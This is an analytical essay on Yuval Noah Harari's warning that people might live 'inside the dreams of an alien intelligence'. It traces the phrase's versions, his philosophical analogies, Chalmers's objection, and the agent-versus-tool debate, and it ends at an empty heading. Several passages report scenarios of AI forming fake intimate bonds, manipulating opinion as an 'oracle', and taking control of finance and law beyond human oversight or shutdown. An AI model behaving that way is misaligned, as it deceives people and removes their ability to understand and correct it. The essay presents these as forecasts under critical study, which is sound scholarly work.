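# Harari's warning of "living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence"

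## What Harari wrote in 2023

"Living inside the dreams of an alien intelligence" is a phrase from an essay about artificial intelligence (AI) by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. The Economist published the essay on 28 April 2023 as *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, and the Israeli news site Ynet ran the full text as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. Harari argued that AI had gained a command of language, that human societies depend on language, and that people might therefore come to live in a culture whose stories, laws and beliefs no human had made.

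Harari, born in 1976, began as a historian of medieval and Renaissance warfare. He lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is a research fellow at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His book *Sapiens*, published in English in 2014, is available in nearly 40 languages, according to *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024). In *Sapiens*, Harari tries to explain how one species of ape came to run the planet. He claims that gossip can hold together a group of about 150 people, and that anything larger needs a common myth. Two Catholics who have never met can go on crusade together because both believe the same story, an example Eliason copied into reading notes on the book. Such a myth is a shared fiction, something that exists because many people accept it, like money, a legal right or a nation. A shared fiction differs from a false belief,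 because someone who expects a banknote to buy bread is not mistaken as long as the baker expects the same.

The essay appeared during a busy few weeks for AI. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022 and a far more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, described Microsoft and Google racing to offer their own tools. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, which Harari signed, asking laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two days later, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) gave a first version of the argument in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in The New York Times. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a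 nonprofit that wants technology to serve the public interest. In April Harari gave a talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), at the Frontiers Forum, a conference about the ecological crisis. Whole passages recur almost word for word across the two essays and the talk. The talk is the longest of the three and often includes a step in the argument that the printed essay skips.

### From language to culture

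Harari began by telling the Frontiers audience that AI could be dangerous without becoming conscious or learning to move about the physical world. Science fiction about killer robots assumes that it must first do both, he said, and in April 2023 AI seemed far from doing either. He thought the ability to handle language, in which he included sounds and images as well as words, was enough.

The reason is that Harari sees language as the operating system of a civilisation, comparing it to the basic software on which a computer's other programs run. He argues that human rights are not in anybody's DNA, and that people created them by telling stories and writing laws, just as they created gods by inventing myths and writing scripture. Money is his most detailed example. More than 90% of it exists only as digital information rather than banknotes, and he says its value rests on the stories that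 bankers, finance ministers and "cryptocurrency gurus" tell about it. He jokes that Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff created little of value but were very good storytellers.

Harari's claim that AI has "hacked" this system means that a machine can now write the kind of text from which people make institutions. He doesn't accuse any AI of intending a break-in, though the verb suggests one. He is also inconsistent about how far AI had advanced. In the talk he said that its mastery of language already exceeded average human ability, but in The Economist he asked what would happen "once" a non-human intelligence became better than the average person at stories, melodies, laws and scriptures.

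Harari asked readers to think about the American presidential election of 2024 and about AI tools that mass-produce political content, fake news and scriptures for new cults. Worrying about pupils who get AI to write their homework, he wrote, "misses the big picture". His model for the cults was QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers collected anonymous online messages and interpreted them as a sacred text. As far as anyone knew, people had written all of those messages and bots had only helped to spread them. Religions have always claimed a non-human source for their holy books, and Harari thought the claim might soon be true. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* highlighted these passages on politics and cults, and called the argument better than "the usual Luddite scare".

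Ordinary debate has a similar problem. A person may spend hours arguing about abortion or the war in Ukraine with a bot that seems to be another person. Nobody gains anything by changing a bot's declared opinion, but Harari said in the talk that the bot learns more about the person the longer they talk and can shape its messages to suit.

Harari next discusses fake intimacy, his name for a person's emotional attachment to an AI that feels nothing in return. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in June 2022 that LaMDA, the chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. Google dismissed him. Harari thought the claim "probably false" and was more interested in Lemoine's willingness to risk his job for it. If AI can lead people to do that, he asked, "what else could it induce them to do?" He argued that social media companies had spent the previous decade competing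 for people's attention and that the competition was now shifting to intimacy, which is more effective for winning votes or selling products. One engineer's decision is weak evidence about millions of users, but it supports a narrower point that Harari's argument depends on, that a program without feelings can lead someone to risk a job out of loyalty to it.

AI could also change what people think without any such attachment. People may come to use a single AI adviser as an "all-knowing oracle", which would leave them little reason to search the web, read a newspaper or look at an advertisement. If most people put most of their questions to one source, that source will shape their opinions even if its answers are truthful and only tend to emphasize some things over others. Harari said in the talk that those who stood to gain were AI itself "or the people and companies that control the new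 AI oracles".

Harari's essay goes beyond a warning about better-equipped propaganda by claiming that AI can create culture as well as spread it. He defines history as the interaction between biology and culture, between needs such as food and sex and creations such as religions and laws. Printing presses and radios spread cultural ideas but never produced any. AI will probably imitate its human models at first, he wrote, and then move further from them each year, until the human-dominated part of history is over. He supports this forecast with an analogy to chess, which appears in the talk and in The New York Times. No human can now hope to beat a computer at chess, and he asks what would happen if the same became true in art, politics or religion. The comparison gives only limited help, because chess has fixed rules and a winner that both sides recognise, and religion has neither.

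The sentence about dreams comes next, followed by three old images of deception, which are Descartes's demon (an all-powerful deceiver imagined in the 17th century), Plato's cave (prisoners who take shadows on a wall for reality) and maya (an Indian term for the illusory appearance of the ordinary world). Harari concludes that people might end up behind "a curtain of illusions", a false picture of the world that they could neither tear away nor notice. In March, Harari and two colleagues had used the same phrase for something they believed had already happened. They wrote that the simple AI that chooses posts for social media feeds had been enough to create such a curtain, which polarised societies and "unraveled democracy". This precedent doesn't fully support Harari's conclusion, because the same passage says that everyone was by now aware of the downside of social media, while Harari feared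 an illusion that people could not notice.

### What he wanted done

Harari briefly granted that AI might help to cure cancer or solve the ecological crisis, but left it to the people who build AI to argue for its benefits. His model for a response was the handling of nuclear technology. After 1945, he wrote, governments reshaped the international order so that a technology able to destroy civilisation would mostly do good. He argued that AI leaves less time to respond because, unlike a nuclear bomb, it can help to make more powerful versions of itself.

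In March, Harari and his co-authors had mainly asked world leaders to buy time, and Mollman remarked that they offered no specific ideas on regulation. Five weeks later, Harari proposed that companies should have to pass safety checks before releasing powerful AI tools to the public, just as drug companies must test for short-term and long-term side effects. He wanted a new regulator, equivalent to the US Food and Drug Administration, to enforce this, and said "we need it yesterday". The first rule he would pass was a legal duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

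Harari's proposed safety checks apply to the release of AI systems. The open letter had asked for a pause in training, but at the Frontiers Forum Harari said that he did not want to stop all research. He argued that laboratories can study a virus without releasing it, and that they could treat AI the same way. His comparison with drugs is harder to apply than he allowed, because a drug trial has a control group and a list of symptoms to watch for. The harm that most concerned him, a slow change in who makes a culture, would appear only after release and across a whole society, and he did not describe a test for it.

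An audience member at the forum objected that anybody can train an AI in a basement, unlike building a nuclear reactor. Harari answered that the powerful systems still took enormous computing power and money, so a few corporations and governments led the field. He conceded that global rules would be very hard to get in an arms race. The European Union or the United States could, however, adopt the disclosure rule alone and benefit from it, whatever authoritarian states did. Harari argued that the rule also avoids the quarrel over censorship, because freedom of expression is a human right and bots do not have it.

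The rule addresses only part of Harari's argument. It would expose a bot that poses as a fellow citizen in a debate about abortion. It would do little about people relying on a chatbot as an oracle, since they already know it is an AI. It also wouldn't have changed anything for Lemoine, who became attached to LaMDA even though he knew it was a program.

Harari expected readers to object that caution would give the advantage to ruthless autocracies. He replied "Just the opposite", arguing that careless deployment brings social chaos, which hurts democracies more. A democracy is a conversation among many people about what to do, and conversation depends on language. Once people cannot tell whether they are talking to a human being or a machine, they lose the means of governing themselves. A dictatorship needs no such conversation, and in the talk he added that it can contain chaos more easily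 than an open society can. He concluded that a country that waits for the damage before it regulates will have lost the public debate it needs to regulate democratically, and may be left with only authoritarian regulation. This is a good reply to anyone who wants chatbots released quickly for the sake of national strength. It is a weaker reply to someone who fears falling behind in research or weapons, because Harari's proposals leave research alone.

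### The sentence and its versions

Harari uses "alien" to mean an intelligence that works and decides in ways that are not human. A philosopher in the Frontiers audience asked why he had switched from "artificial", which at least suggests human control. Harari replied that he objected to "artificial" for that reason. People make AI, he said, but it increasingly learns and changes by itself, its own developers cannot say what it is able to do, and the older word had become "a kind of wishful thinking". He added that "alien" did not mean evil. He also told the audience that AI had no consciousness so far and did not need any. In September 2023 he gave a further reason for the word, saying that organic biology limits human creativity and that AI is not organic (Fortune, 2023). On the same occasion he compared AI to the arrival of another species, coming "from California".

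The word entered the famous sentence only after March, and it was not the only change.

| Version | When | How certain | What people would live inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harari and colleagues, The New York Times, 24 March 2023 | "soon" | "will" | the "hallucinations of nonhuman intelligence" |
| Harari, The Economist, 28 April 2023 | "in the coming decades" | "might" | the "dreams of an alien intelligence" |
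| Harari, Frontiers Forum, April 2023 | "soon" | "might" | the "dreams and fantasies of an alien intelligence" |

The Economist's version is the most cautious of the three, since it uses "might" and looks decades ahead. The New York Times version is a flat prediction that people will "also" find themselves inside the machine's hallucinations. The word "also", which the other versions lack, softens the prediction, because people would presumably go on living inside human ideas too.

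The change from "hallucination" to "dreams" matters more. People who work on AI use "hallucination" for output that is fluent and false, so the March sentence implies a life among errors. "Dreams" is broader and matches the preceding sentence in The Economist: "For millennia human beings have lived inside the dreams of other humans." Harari explained this sentence in The New York Times and in the talk by saying that people have worshipped gods, pursued ideals of beauty and given their lives to causes that began in the imagination of "some prophet, poet or politician". A dream in this sense is a shared fiction with an author. The Economist's text lacks this explanation, so a reader can easily take "dreams" to mean a simulation or a delirium.

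Quoting only the words about the alien intelligence leaves out "might" and "coming decades", which make the sentence a statement about a possibility some way off. It also leaves out the comparison in the earlier sentence. Harari claims that people have always lived inside somebody's inventions and that AI may become the inventor, not that AI will take away a plain view of reality that people have now.

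Harari uses the sentence again in *Nexus*, his history of information networks, published in September 2024. Blockworks' *On alien intelligence and the end of human history*, a review of the book, quotes it in The Economist's wording, including the reference to decades and the word "might". The reviewer leaves out the line about human dreams and puts the sentence directly after Harari's warning about the end of human history, which makes it sound much more like a prophecy of doom.

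*Nexus* repeats much else from Harari's 2023 essay. Its sixth chapter, according to SuperSummary's study guide, is about how computers differ from printing presses. In passages that readers have collected in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*, Harari repeats that manipulating people doesn't require wiring their brains to computers, and that companies are training chatbots to form intimate relationships with people. He also states there, more firmly than in the essay, that AI is an agent and not a tool. He ended the essay, published in The Economist, by stating that a human had generated the text, and then added, "Or has it?" *Nexus* has a similar line, "the text you've just read might have been generated by the alien intelligence" of a computer, which SuperSummary reads as an irony about Harari's own job.

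## Do Descartes, Plato and maya support the warning?

After the sentence about dreams, Harari writes that people have always known that stories and images can create illusions, and so since ancient times have feared being trapped in a world of them. He gives Descartes, Plato and the sages of India as evidence. But none of the ideas he cites is mainly about storytellers, and each includes a way to escape the illusion.

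### Three deceptions and their exits

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes looks for something he can know for certain by setting aside any belief he has the least reason to doubt. He first doubts his senses, because they have misled him before. He has also often dreamed of sitting by the fire in his robe while he lay undressed in bed, and he finds no sure sign that he is awake. Two and three make five even in a dream, but he doubts arithmetic too, because an all-powerful God might have made him so that he goes wrong every time he adds. He then decides to suppose that a cunning, all-powerful demon has faked the sky, the earth and his own hands. The demon gives him no new reason for doubt, but it helps him resist his habit of returning to old opinions. He remarks that such distrust will do no harm, because for now he is concerned with knowledge and not with action.

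Harari writes that Descartes "feared" this demon, but Descartes used it as a method of doubt. Harari also leaves out the other five meditations. In the second, Descartes notices that a demon cannot deceive someone who does not exist, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. He goes on to argue that God exists and is no deceiver, and that the physical world therefore exists. By the end he calls his earlier doubts ridiculous. He concludes that he can tell waking from dreaming, because memory joins waking events into one continuous life, while people in dreams appear from nowhere and vanish. This answer to the doubts depends on God, and a reader who rejects that step keeps little more than the certainty of existing.

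In Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates describes people who have lived in an underground den since childhood, chained by the legs and neck so that they can see only the wall in front of them. A fire burns behind them. Between the fire and the prisoners, people walk along a low wall carrying statues and figures of animals, which cast shadows on the wall the prisoners face. Some of the carriers talk, and an echo makes the shadows seem to speak. The prisoners name the shadows and honour whoever is best at guessing which will come next. When one gets free, the light hurts his eyes, and the real objects look less true to him than the shadows did. Somebody has to drag him up into the sun. If he goes back down, he can no longer see in the dark. The others laugh at him, and they would kill anyone who tried to lead them out.

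Harari calls the blank wall in Plato's cave "a screen." The comparison with televisions and phones is fair, but Socrates explains that the cave stands for the whole visible world, and the climb out of it for the mind's ascent to what only thought can grasp. On that reading, switching off every screen would not free the prisoners, because everything else they see is also a shadow.

Maya has no single meaning. Its best-known interpreter is Śaṅkara, an eighth-century philosopher of Advaita Vedanta, the Hindu school which holds that only brahman, the undivided existence beneath everything else, finally exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śaṅkara* explains the idea with his example of a clay pot. If a potter reshapes the pot into a plate, the pot is gone but the clay remains, so the clay is more real than the pot, which is only a name and a shape. Śaṅkara thinks that the universe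 depends on brahman in the same way. The everyday world is "less-than-real", like a magic trick, though nobody has to be performing it. It is not a private hallucination, because people agree about what they perceive. *Sankara's Doctrine of Maya* (Oldmeadow, 1992) traces the apparent gap between the world and brahman to ignorance, which ends when people recognise that their own consciousness is brahman.

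Buddhists used the idea differently. Śaṅkara rejected the view of one Buddhist school, Yogācāra, that the world is mental, and he thought another, Madhyamaka, nihilistic for denying that anything lies beneath appearances. In Mahayana Buddhism more broadly, according to Philopedia, everything that depends on causes is like an illusion because it has no essence of its own, and the comparison trains people not to cling to things. Harari's gloss, that people kill and die for fictions in their own minds, is much narrower than Śaṅkara's doctrine, which treats mountains as well as nations as maya.

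| | Where the error comes from | How much is false | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes's demon | One deceiver, on purpose | Possibly everything except the thinker's existence | Argument |
| Plato's cave | People carrying objects, for reasons Plato does not give | Everything the prisoners have ever seen | A painful climb, with help |
| Maya, for Śaṅkara | Ignorance | The separate existence of things | Knowledge |
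| Harari's curtain of illusions | AI, and perhaps its owners | Whatever people learn through culture | None, once it is in place |

Plato's cave comes closest to a culture made by AI. Its shadows are cast by manufactured objects, and a whole community shares them, with its own vocabulary and experts. The people carrying the objects need not intend to deceive anyone, which fits Harari's view, since he sees no sign that AI is conscious. Descartes' demon fits worst, because it is a single being that deliberately deceives its victim about everything, even arithmetic.

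*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the demon as a model. It argues that users can also hallucinate with a chatbot, so that the two share a delusion, whereas most discussion treats chatbots as hallucinating "at us" when they produce errors. At the end of the First Meditation, Descartes describes a prisoner who dreams that he is free, begins to suspect that he is asleep, and goes along with the dream because he likes it. A person attached to a flattering chatbot resembles this prisoner more than the demon's victim.

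### From machine-made culture to an illusion nobody notices

Harari does not set out his argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows. People know most of the world through culture. Humans have made that culture until now, but AI will increasingly make it. People may therefore end up with a false picture of the world without knowing it.

The argument's premises don't mention falsehood, and a machine can write true sentences. The March 2023 essay partly fills this gap. In a passage reproduced in *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023), Harari and his colleagues imagine a non-human intelligence that shapes "a large percentage" of stories, laws and policies and exploits the biases and addictions of the human mind. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, Harari adds that truth is costly and complicated while fiction is cheap and simple.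 These are good reasons to expect more false stories, but a curtain of illusions requires deception that is both pervasive and undetectable. A lie that people can see through doesn't trap them, however often they hear it, and if a lie they can't see through concerns only one subject, the rest of what they know may eventually expose it.

Rival AIs make such a curtain harder to maintain. Descartes' demon has no competitor, but Harari expects AIs to fight each other for people's affection and votes. If one chatbot reports that a bill passed and another that it failed, anyone who asks both learns that at least one is wrong. It is harder to find out which, and two systems that learned from the same texts might share a mistake. If each person in a country trusted only their favourite AI, few might notice even frequent contradictions, although a single reporter could find them by comparing the answers.

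People can also check some things by going to look. Descartes mentions towers that seem round from a distance but turn out to be square close up. He also mentions a star that looks no bigger than a candle flame, an impression that only astronomy can correct, and nearly everyone has to read about the astronomy rather than do it. People can see a flooded street or an empty shop shelf for themselves, but most rely on reports for a distant war, a century of climate records or a national vote count. Most of the subjects that worry Harari are of this second kind.

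A false picture of the world should also produce bad forecasts. If a medicine does nothing, patients fail to recover, whatever they have read about it. Plato shows the limit of this check, since some of his prisoners predict the shadows well without suspecting that they are shadows. Many political beliefs also predict very little. For example, almost any event is consistent with a belief about what the other party secretly wants.

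These checks make a total and undetectable deception very unlikely as long as AIs compete and people can inspect part of the world themselves. They do much less to prevent false beliefs about remote subjects among people who never compare sources. A defender of Harari can fairly reply that this would be bad enough, and that an illusion people could notice but don't would do much the same damage. That is still a weaker claim than Harari's, and it leaves more room for a remedy, because reporters, courts and teachers can correct an illusion that most people overlook but not one that nobody is able to notice.

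### A banknote and an election

A rough way to tell a shared fiction from an illusion is to ask whether it could continue if everybody learned the truth. Money is a shared fiction, so a customer and a baker are under no illusion when they exchange a banknote for bread. If both read Harari's essay and learned that money rests on stories, the baker would still accept the note the next morning. The belief that candidate A won an election in which candidate B got more votes is an illusion. The ballots would stay the same even if the whole country shared that belief, and an honest look at the count would end it.

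Real cases often mix illusion and shared fiction. A forged banknote involves an illusion even while shops accept it, because the people who use it are wrong about who printed it. In an election, the rule that the candidate with more votes takes office is a shared fiction, but the vote count is a fact. If AI falsely persuaded a country that candidate A had won, A might still govern, with real police and taxes, and a working institution would depend on a false belief about the count.

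Harari's argument relies on shared fictions in one place and illusions in another. His sentence about dreams requires only shared fictions. AI could draft the laws, design the currency and write the scriptures, and people could live by them knowing all of this. Their complaint would be about power, meaning who chose these rules and who benefits from them. The curtain he describes requires illusions that nobody can notice. Harari treats fictions and illusions as the same thing in his lines on maya, where "fictions in our own minds" become "this or that illusion" a sentence later. He thereby extends the alarm appropriate to Descartes's demon to money and law, about which people need not be mistaken at all. They could be mistaken about who wrote a law, if they thought human legislators had, but Harari's disclosure rule would deal with that if it were extended from conversations to documents.

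### Chalmers's objection

*Reality+* (2022), by the philosopher David Chalmers, came out before Harari's essay. It also begins from Descartes's demon, Plato's cave and maya, but reaches a very different conclusion. For maya, Chalmers retells a Hindu folk tale in which the god Vishnu gives the sage Narada a second life as a woman, Sushila, who marries a king and loses her sons and grandsons in a war. Vishnu then tells the grieving Sushila that her life was only an illusion. Chalmers disagrees, writing that "simulations are not illusions", because Narada really did live that life.

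Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+* that a photon is whatever plays the role of a photon in physics. If people are living in a lifelong computer simulation, digital processes play that role, so photons exist and are digital. The same reasoning applies to tables, so they would also be real in a simulation, and most ordinary beliefs would be true. Chalmers doesn't think anybody can know whether they are in a simulation, and he argues that none of the standard answers to Descartes, including the appeal to God, settles the question.

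This undermines any quick inference from "a non-human intelligence made it" to "it is an illusion". It does not apply to stories in general, because it depends on a simulation having roughly the same pattern of causes as the thing it simulates. A simulated bridge has digital parts that hold up digital traffic, but nothing collapses in a false report that a bridge has collapsed. Chalmers says that other people can still deceive us. He discusses deepfakes in a separate chapter and draws only limited conclusions about simulations that are local or temporary.

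Shared fictions fall somewhere between the bridge and the report. *It's real All the way down*, a discussion of the book, lists Chalmers's five marks of reality: a thing exists, has causal powers, does not depend on minds, is not illusory and is genuine. Money has causal powers, but its value depends on minds. We can therefore call it real in some of these senses without any argument about simulations.

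Chalmers also argues that people can live well in a virtual world, but he means people who build their own lives there, not people in a machine that has programmed their experiences in advance. In an interview with Brady (2022) about the film *The Matrix*, he declined to call life inside and outside the simulation "exactly on par". An AI that shaped what people wanted could take away much of the choice that Chalmers values, even if they still lived in the real world.

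### Harari's best reply

In a response to the essay, Econlib quotes the line about the curtain and doubts that an artificial mind will ever say "I think, therefore I am", except by plagiarising Descartes. In the *Meditations*, however, the demon's victim has that thought, and Harari's argument does not require AI to have any thoughts. Another response, Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari*, starts from the philosopher John Searle's notion of "strong" AI, a machine with genuine understanding, and objects to treating AI as either a saviour or a destroyer. That objection is about what AI is, whereas the three images are about the people living under an illusion.

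Harari's best reply to the objections is already in his essay, where he says that people have always lived inside the dreams of other humans. He can grant that money is not an illusion, that AI often writes the truth and that nobody was ever outside the cave, and still argue that AI changes who carries the statues that cast the shadows. Until now the carriers have been human, with the same need for food and fear of death as the prisoners. This version is stronger than the one about the curtain because it can hold even if nobody is deceived, as long as machine authors differ from human ones in a way that matters.

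In 2026 Harari developed this version and said less about deception. InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a lecture at Oxford in which he said that every verbal construction in a person's mind had so far come from a human mind, their own or someone else's. He said AI would soon produce more and more of them, much as machines now make most furniture. He saw a danger in this because people identify with their thoughts, so whoever makes the thoughts controls the people, but he did not think the change bad in itself. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records a London event on 5 October at which he predicted that AI would take over everything made of words and said that everyone should ask, "what am I beyond the words?"

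The advice is close to the view of Śaṅkara, who also thought that people mistake names and forms for what they really are. The two differ over scripture. Śaṅkara accepted that all existence is one on the authority of the Upanishads, a body of sacred texts, while Harari told the London audience that AI can take over any religion in which a text controls everything. Harari's question makes sense as a response to living inside AI's dreams, since a person can notice a thought without obeying it, whoever wrote it. It helps less against the curtain of illusions, because standing back from one's thoughts does not show which are true.

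## Is AI alien, or made from human culture?

If machines come to write most of a culture, the result will depend on how much they differ from human writers. Harari thinks they differ a great deal. Since 2024 he has mostly explained this by saying that AI is an agent, which makes decisions itself, rather than a tool, which carries out a person's decisions. Several critics answer that "alien" is the wrong word because AI is made of human writing and follows human orders.

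### The knife that decides

Harari made the case most fully at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) begins with him comparing AI to a knife. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but Harari said AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". He said it can also invent new kinds of knives, as well as new music, medicine and money.

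Making decisions is a weak test by itself, since a thermostat decides when to switch on the heating. Invention is a stricter test, and Harari's usual example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an El País interview by Jiménez Barca (2026), he said that AlphaGo won by inventing a new way to play. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to commentators, but AlphaGo went on to win.

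Harari argued at Davos that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people, and so "Everything made of words will be taken over by AI." He named law, books and religion. But however well AI drafts a statute, a legislature still has to pass it and courts have to apply it. On Harari's own theory, the law works only because people accept it.

Harari partly fills this gap with legal personhood. The law already treats companies as persons, as well as some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Until now, human trustees or executives have had to make decisions for these legal persons. An AI could manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company without a human deciding for it. Harari asked the leaders in the audience whether their countries would recognise AIs as persons, and what they would do if the United States did so first. Legal personhood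 is a real route from writing words to holding power, although a parliament can refuse to grant it.

Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, doubted that people would value machine writing as much as human writing, just as a robot that outran Usain Bolt would impress them less than Bolt does. Harari replied that people define themselves by thinking and have never defined themselves by running. That explains why AI might hurt their pride, but it doesn't answer Tracey's question about whether readers would still want human authors.

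### From illusion to loss of control

In 2023 Harari mostly asked what people would believe, but he now asks who will be in charge. The change was already visible in 2024, when he told Noema that AI would not need a robot army to gain power. He said a tax lawyer is helpless on the savannah but, inside the American legal system, more powerful than all the lions in the world. AIs could gain power in the same way, by deciding who gets loans, jobs and university places. In his view, people should fear "the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators", and nobody could switch off billions of them at once without shutting down the hospitals and armies that depend on them.

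In August 2026 Harari told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that AI would take over within ten years if development kept accelerating, and that it might cross some critical thresholds by 2028. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) put the 2028 forecast in its headline. His main example, in a Russian translation published by InoSMI, was finance. He said that few people understand the bond market now, and that AIs could devise instruments far more complicated than bonds, until humans understood finance as little as cows understand the chequebooks and shares that control their lives. A president would hear that the market had crashed and that the AI recommended some remedy, and nobody could explain the crash or the remedy.

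Nobody in this story holds a false belief. Money is still a shared fiction, but no human can understand it any longer. Most of the objections to the curtain of illusions therefore don't apply to this scenario. It depends on a prediction that banks and governments will hand over to AI decisions they cannot check. Harari thinks people are already shifting their trust to algorithms, because many who distrust editors accept whatever news an algorithm puts in their feed.

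Harari does not call the outcome inevitable. The Nerve reports that in October 2026 he told the London audience that people should use existing AI in medicine and transport but should not race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This limit would last longer than the six-month pause in training that he backed in 2023. He argued that "There is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one," and said that chickens do not control humans. There are counterexamples when the gap is small, since many managers direct people cleverer than themselves. But Harari expects a gap at least as wide as the one between humans and chickens, and nobody has evidence either way for that case.

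Harari already feared losing control of AI before his emphasis changed. In May 2023 the French magazine Le Point arranged a debate between him and Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Meta. Grallet and Pons (2023), in *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*, quote Harari as saying "For now, we are still in control", but perhaps not "in the very near future". More than three years later, in London, he said "Right now, we are still in control", so his predictions about timing deserve some caution.

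### Human text and human orders

Dialektika objects that Harari confuses the tool with its users. It argues that ChatGPT mirrors people's own language and does nothing until somebody types a prompt. In its example, an older version of ChatGPT answered "blue" when given the words "The sky is". When the prompt also asked it to complete the sentence, it wrote that the sky is blue during the day and dark at night. If so much depends on the prompt, talk of an AI that hacks civilisation draws attention away from the humans who design, sell and instruct it.

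Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop the argument further in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in the journal Science, which compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of human text and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes such models as less like minds than "a new form of information retrieval".

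Farrell and his co-authors also say the mistake is tempting because people have always found large systems easier to think about as characters. The co-authors call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that people have long spoken of nations, bureaucracies and markets as if they had intentions. They list Harari among those who speculate about sweeping transformations, citing his earlier suggestion that AI might strengthen authoritarian mind control.

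Harari came closest to a reply at Davos, when he responded to the claim that AI is "glorified autocomplete". He asked the audience to notice the next word that came into their minds and say where it came from, which most people can't do. But this reply weakens the case for calling AI "alien", because if human thought also consists of producing one word after another, AI is more like people than Harari usually allows.

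Harari has a better answer on prompts, though he does not spell it out. A prompt may set a goal and leave every later choice to the machine. Companies now give language models tasks that take hours, and the models choose their own steps, so the person who wrote the prompt has not decided everything that follows. This also weakens the claim in Science that large models are fundamentally different from agents and will remain so as they get bigger. The comparison with bureaucracies holds up better. A bureaucracy is made up entirely of people and can still do things that none of them wanted, which is close to what Harari says about AI bureaucrats.

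The charge about responsibility fits Harari's vocabulary more than his opinions. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces an interview in which he explains why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. Abe's *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia* (2026) takes its headline from his remark that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to those companies. He told Minton Beddoes that it was irresponsible of Elon Musk, who runs one of them, to describe an AI takeover as inevitable. Calling something an agent also doesn't excuse its owner, just as a dog's owner is still liable when the dog decides to bite.

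Harari conflates two fears, however. At Davos he compared AIs to immigrants and warned that they would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States. An AI loyal to a corporation is under control, but by the wrong people. Company law and competition policy can deal with that, but they would do little about an AI that obeyed nobody, the danger he stressed in London.

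### A staff of clever machines

In Le Point, LeCun compared AI to a knife, which people can use to cook or to kill, and said they will use AI for what they find useful. He predicted that AI will amplify human intelligence, so that everyone has something like a staff of assistants smarter than they are. He said that he tried to work only with people smarter than himself, and that nobody need feel threatened by that. He compared the result to printing, which set off religious conflict in 16th-century Europe but also brought the Enlightenment, science and democracy.

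Harari answered that a knife cannot decide whether to kill or to save a life in surgery. He accepted the history of printing and added imperialism and the wars of religion to it. Europe survived those wars, he argued, because its technology was too weak to destroy everyone. Industrial societies learned from Nazism and Soviet communism only after millions had died, and people may not get the chance to learn from a mistake of that size with AI. He also doubted that AI assistants would serve their users. An assistant that gave good advice 95% of the time would earn a person's trust, and its owners could use the other 5% to push that person's politics toward their own.

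Harari and LeCun are closer on machine agency than they may appear. LeCun went further than Harari, saying there was no question that machines would become at least as intelligent as humans, and that machines able to plan and set goals would have something like emotions. They disagree about whether such machines would remain obedient. LeCun said they would serve people and have no desire to dominate, but he gave little argument for this in the debate.

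Their sharpest exchange was about Facebook. Harari said that its algorithms, given the goal of increasing the time people spent there, had discovered by themselves that hate keeps people looking. LeCun, who worked for the company, replied that this described the site in about 2015, that the company had measured the bad effects and redesigned its ranking, and that AI now helped to remove hate speech. Each has a point, because the algorithm chose a method that nobody had asked for, as an agent does in Harari's sense, but people had set its goal and could change it, as they can with a tool. Harari's examples mostly show AI choosing the means. But he compares AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and such a knife would also choose the end, which neither Facebook's algorithm nor AlphaGo did.

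Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Montreal AI institute Mila, took Harari's side that same month. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* describes their meeting on 24 May 2023. Bengio, who had also signed the open letter, said that humans were still smarter overall than the AI of the day, but that future systems could get out of control in a few years or in decades. He saw this uncertainty as a reason to prepare for the worst. Harari said at the meeting, "Ultimately, the problem is us, not AI", which would have supported Dialektika's argument, but he has since moved towards Bengio's emphasis.

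Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the company that built AlphaGo and now head of AI at Microsoft, is harder to place on one side. The Economist brought him and Harari together in September 2023 to debate how to control AI and whether it could ever have agency. They met again for The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (18 November 2026) to discuss whether much greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Their views overlap in the Noema interview, which quotes Suleyman's observation that the internet gives power to billions of people while concentrating it in a few giant companies. Harari expanded on the point about concentration, arguing that AI rewards whoever gathers the most data.

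### Lemieux's worry about the state

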